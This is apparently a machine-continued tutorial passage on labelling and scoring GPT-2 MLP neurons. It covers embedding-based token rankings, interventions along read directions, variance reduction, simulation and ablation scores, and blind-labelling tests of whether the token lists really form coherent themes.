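Suppose a neuron is active at 1,000 positions out of a million. The listed tokens occur 9,000 times and cover 900 of the active positions. Recall is 90%, precision is 10% and F1 is only 0.18. Plain accuracy would hide the problem, because the list makes the right prediction at 99.2% of positions. (Predicting that the neuron is never active would do even better, at 99.9%.)

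The test passages should include moderate activations as well as the highest. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note that the behaviour they want to explain sometimes depends on activity well below a neuron's peak. The passages should also be ones that nobody used to write the label. This test doesn't cover tokens that are absent from the corpus, so the fixed context is the only check on them.

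### Changing the embedding along the read direction

The previous comparisons are observational. To intervene, the analyst can change the vector at one position by a small amount $\delta$ along the read direction:

$$x' = x + \delta\,\frac{w}{|w|}, \qquad z' = \frac{w\cdot x + \delta\,|w|}{s'} + b.$$

If the change comes just before the MLP, this result follows from the algebra and tests only the code. Changing the token embedding at the start is more informative because the attention layer also receives the new vector, and its output may strengthen or cancel the change. The analyst should change only the input at that position, because editing $W_E$ itself would also affect other occurrences of the token and the model's output scores.

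A weak response to a very large change is not evidence against the direction. The scale $s'$ grows with $\delta$, so the pre-activation levels off at $\sqrt{768}\,|w| + b$ when the change comes just before the MLP.

A natural experiment is to remove a trigger token's component along the read direction:

$$e' = e - \frac{e\cdot w}{|w|^2}\,w.$$

If " said" still activates the neuron, the remaining input must come from position or attention. One can also give a neutral token the same response as " said" and check whether the neutral token now activates the neuron. A change of the same length at right angles to $w$ serves as a control and should have much less effect.

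These interventions test the read direction but not the label, since they work equally well whether or not the tokens share a theme. To test the label, the analyst can replace " said" in real sentences with a verb of speaking that isn't on the list. If the verb has a low embedding response and the neuron stays inactive, the ranking was right and the label was too broad.

### Variance reduction and unigram neurons

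In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues used a single number to measure how well a yes-or-no label accounts for a neuron's activity. Let $v$ be the neuron's activations over a corpus, $y$ a label that is 1 where the description applies and 0 elsewhere, and $\beta$ the share of positions where $y=1$. The reduction in variance is

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}.$$

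The numerator is the variance within the two groups. The result is 1 if the label accounts for all the variance and 0 if both groups have the same average activation.

Suppose a label applies to 1% of positions, where the activation averages 3 with a variance of 1. Elsewhere the average is 0 and the variance is 0.01. The label then reduces the variance by 82%. Adding an equal number of random positions to the label lowers this reduction to 40%, and leaving out a random half of the correct positions lowers it to 41%. The measure therefore penalises labels that cover too many positions or too few.

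For a yes-or-no label, the reduction equals the square of the correlation between $v$ and $y$. Squaring removes the sign, so a list of tokens that switch the neuron off can also score well. The analyst needs to check which group has the higher average.

Gurnee and colleagues applied several hundred such tests to neurons that behaved similarly in copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points. The most common type was the unigram neuron, which is active almost exactly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. These neurons were mostly in the first two layers, and many had near duplicates for the same word. Some duplicates responded differently to versions of the word, such as "on" as a separate word and "on" inside a longer one.

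They also found neurons that respond most strongly to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Such neurons existed for 18 of the 26 letters.

Embedding responses should work best for unigram neurons because their trigger is the current token. But Gurnee and colleagues' results don't show that most first-layer neurons are unigram neurons, because they started with only the neurons that passed their threshold for similarity across copies of the model. These were 1.23% of the neurons in their medium-sized model and 4.16% in the small one.

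Shifting the labels by one position revealed neurons that respond to the previous token, such as one that is active after a comma. These neurons were most common in layers 4 to 6. A ranking for the current token would miss their trigger.

To apply the formula to a ranked list, an analyst can set $y=1$ wherever the current token is among the top $k$, choose the $k$ that reduces the variance most on half of the corpus, and report the reduction on the other half. A lookup table that predicts each token's average activation gives an upper limit for predictions from the current token alone. If the list reduces the variance by 30% and the table by 35%, the list captures most of what the current token can explain. If the table instead reduces it by 80%, the list is missing important tokens.

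Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) also used token lookup tables as a baseline in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. By comparing neurons with token baselines, one of the researchers found neurons with less obvious triggers, including some that respond to similes.

### Simulation scoring

The main purpose of that project was to test written descriptions automatically. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and wrote a short description of the neuron. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 was given five excerpts of 64 tokens each. A second copy of GPT-4 then used only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

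Bills and colleagues also tested whether the predictions were good enough to stand in for the neuron. They replaced its activation $n$ with the predicted value $\hat a(x)$ and compared the model's output probabilities $m$ before and after. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula for this ablation score as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n=\hat a(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}.$$

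JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions and is averaged over token positions. The constant $\mu$ is the neuron's mean activation. The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the mean. The score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

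Most descriptions did poorly. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had a description that scored at least 0.8. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring description could fail on unusual text, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

Descriptions with high scores can still be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the top-scoring 0.6% of neurons and found that their descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Interventions gave no evidence that the neurons played a causal role in how the model handles the described concepts.

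Feldhus and Kopf (2025) also note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that the simulator is itself a language model that nobody fully understands, so a high score may partly reflect the simulator's skill at guessing patterns.

Embedding responses avoid this problem because they predict a number for every token. An analyst can correlate those numbers with the true activations and separately score the label with a simulator. If the correlation is 0.7 and the label scores 0.3, the ranking is good, but either the label describes the ranking badly or the simulator can't use the label. If both are 0.1, a better label won't help much.

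### Which scores to trust

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by spoiling correct labels. They made a label too specific by removing half of the places where it applied, or too general by adding random places until the number doubled. A good score should fall in both cases. They also checked how well each score identifies the right concept for neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer (1 is perfect). The table shows some of the averages across vision and language models.

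| Score | Falls when too specific | Falls when too general | Picks known concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random texts | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

Plain correlation did best, but it became much less reliable when half the test inputs were chosen from those that activate the neuron most strongly, a common way to save computation. This sampling leaves out most of the ordinary text on which a broad description would make false predictions, so the correlation behaves more like recall. Rank correlation did worst because most of the ranks belong to inputs that neither fit the description nor activate the neuron.

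The problem is worst for rare concepts. In a simulation with perfect neurons, almost every score could detect an overly general label when the concept applied to more than 10% of inputs. A neuron that responds to a few words is usually active far less often than that.

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, and simulation scoring tends to favour broad descriptions like this. A description based on a word-embedding kernel can easily be too broad in the same way, because the kernel gives "stop" the same score whatever precedes it.

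Oikarinen and colleagues argue that tests on sentences a language model writes to fit the description tend instead to favour descriptions that are too specific, because the sentences cover only what the description mentions. ROTATE's sentence test is of this kind, so a description that passes it may still miss most of the neuron's triggers.

*NeuronScope* (2026), which describes neurons with several meanings, still defines its score as the correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out text.

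### Combining weights and activations

Descriptions based on weights and those based on activating texts have different errors, so using both sources can improve a description. Avrahamy and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model wrote better descriptions from top tokens and activating texts together than from either alone. They used this combination as a baseline for ROTATE on 150 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model judged which of two descriptions better explained an activating text, and a win counted only if the judge made the same choice when the descriptions were shown in reverse order.

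On the 100 texts that activated a neuron most, ROTATE and the combined baseline were almost tied. ROTATE had a clearer advantage on texts ranked 100 to 500, where it also won 63% to 69% of comparisons with the strongest descriptions written from activating texts. This makes sense because descriptions written from the strongest activations can miss triggers that produce only moderate ones. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from using weights and how much from ROTATE's many separate lists, so a plain ranking may help less.

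A sensible procedure for GPT-2 would be to draft the label from the ranking, revise it after reading passages from the whole range of activation, and test it on new text. If the ranking and the passages disagree, splitting the pre-activation into token, position and attention terms usually shows why. For example, a passage that strongly activates the neuron on an unlisted token should have a large position or attention term.

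### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The top tokens never cross the threshold | Their pre-activations stay below zero in every fixed context | Include the bias and scale, then look for triggers from position or attention |
| Rare tokens lead the list | Most top tokens are missing from the corpus, or drop after scaling | Rank by scaled response and set a minimum corpus count |
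| The top is coherent but the analyst ignored the bottom | The median token already activates the neuron, or low-ranking context words cancel high-ranking ones | Label both ends and state the sign of each |
| The list mixes unrelated themes | A label for one theme has high precision but low recall | Score each theme separately, then all of them together |
| Random directions produce equally good lists | Blind labellers find as many themes in the random lists | Compare with matched random directions and rely on tests of activity |

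A neuron's top tokens may help activate it even if none of them pushes it past the threshold alone. For example, if " said" raises the pre-activation from −3 to −0.5, a further 1 from attention is enough to activate the neuron. The accurate description is then that " said" contributes to activation, not that it triggers the neuron.

Neurons that respond to several themes need particular care because a narrow label can fit its own examples very well. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a neuron with several meanings as an OR of concepts, so a label that covers only one of them is too specific. If 60% of a neuron's activations are on months and 40% are on cooking terms, the label "months" can have perfect precision, but its recall is only 60%. Widening the label to "everyday vocabulary" would improve recall but greatly reduce precision. "Months or cooking terms" is a less elegant label than either,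 but it is more accurate.

### Over-reading token lists

People are good at finding a theme in almost any group of words and can easily overlook the words that don't fit. For example, Knittel and colleagues linked neuron 12's list to news outlets, but someone told that the neuron detects politics or insults could cite "TRUMP" and "lying" from the same list.

Activating passages have the same problem. Choi and colleagues had a language model propose five descriptions for one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" sounds reasonable but scored 0.01, and a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The best description, which scored 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The neuron apparently responds to spelling, so the descriptions based on meaning were wrong.

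Blind labelling can measure this tendency. The analyst prepares, say, 50 lists from neurons and 50 from random directions matched to the neurons' weights. All the lists go through the same scaling and filtering, because a glitch token left in only one kind would let the labeller tell them apart. A labeller who doesn't know which lists come from neurons sees half of each list's top 40 tokens, in random order, and writes a short label or "no theme".

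A second person gets each label and five sets of tokens, and picks the set that fits the label. One set is the hidden half of the labelled list, and the others come from different lists, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. If the person is right for 60% of the neurons and 45% of the random directions, the neurons' lists have an advantage of 15 percentage points over the random directions' lists, which is smaller than their 40-point margin over guessing.

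The result would show whether neurons have more coherent themes than random directions, not whether a list predicts activity. The top tokens of an artificial neuron built from a random direction would still be the ones whose embeddings raise its input most, so its list could pass the fixed-context test even though training never gave the direction a purpose. A real neuron could also have a list that predicts its activations well but that nobody can label. In that case, it is better to publish the tokens and their scores without a label.
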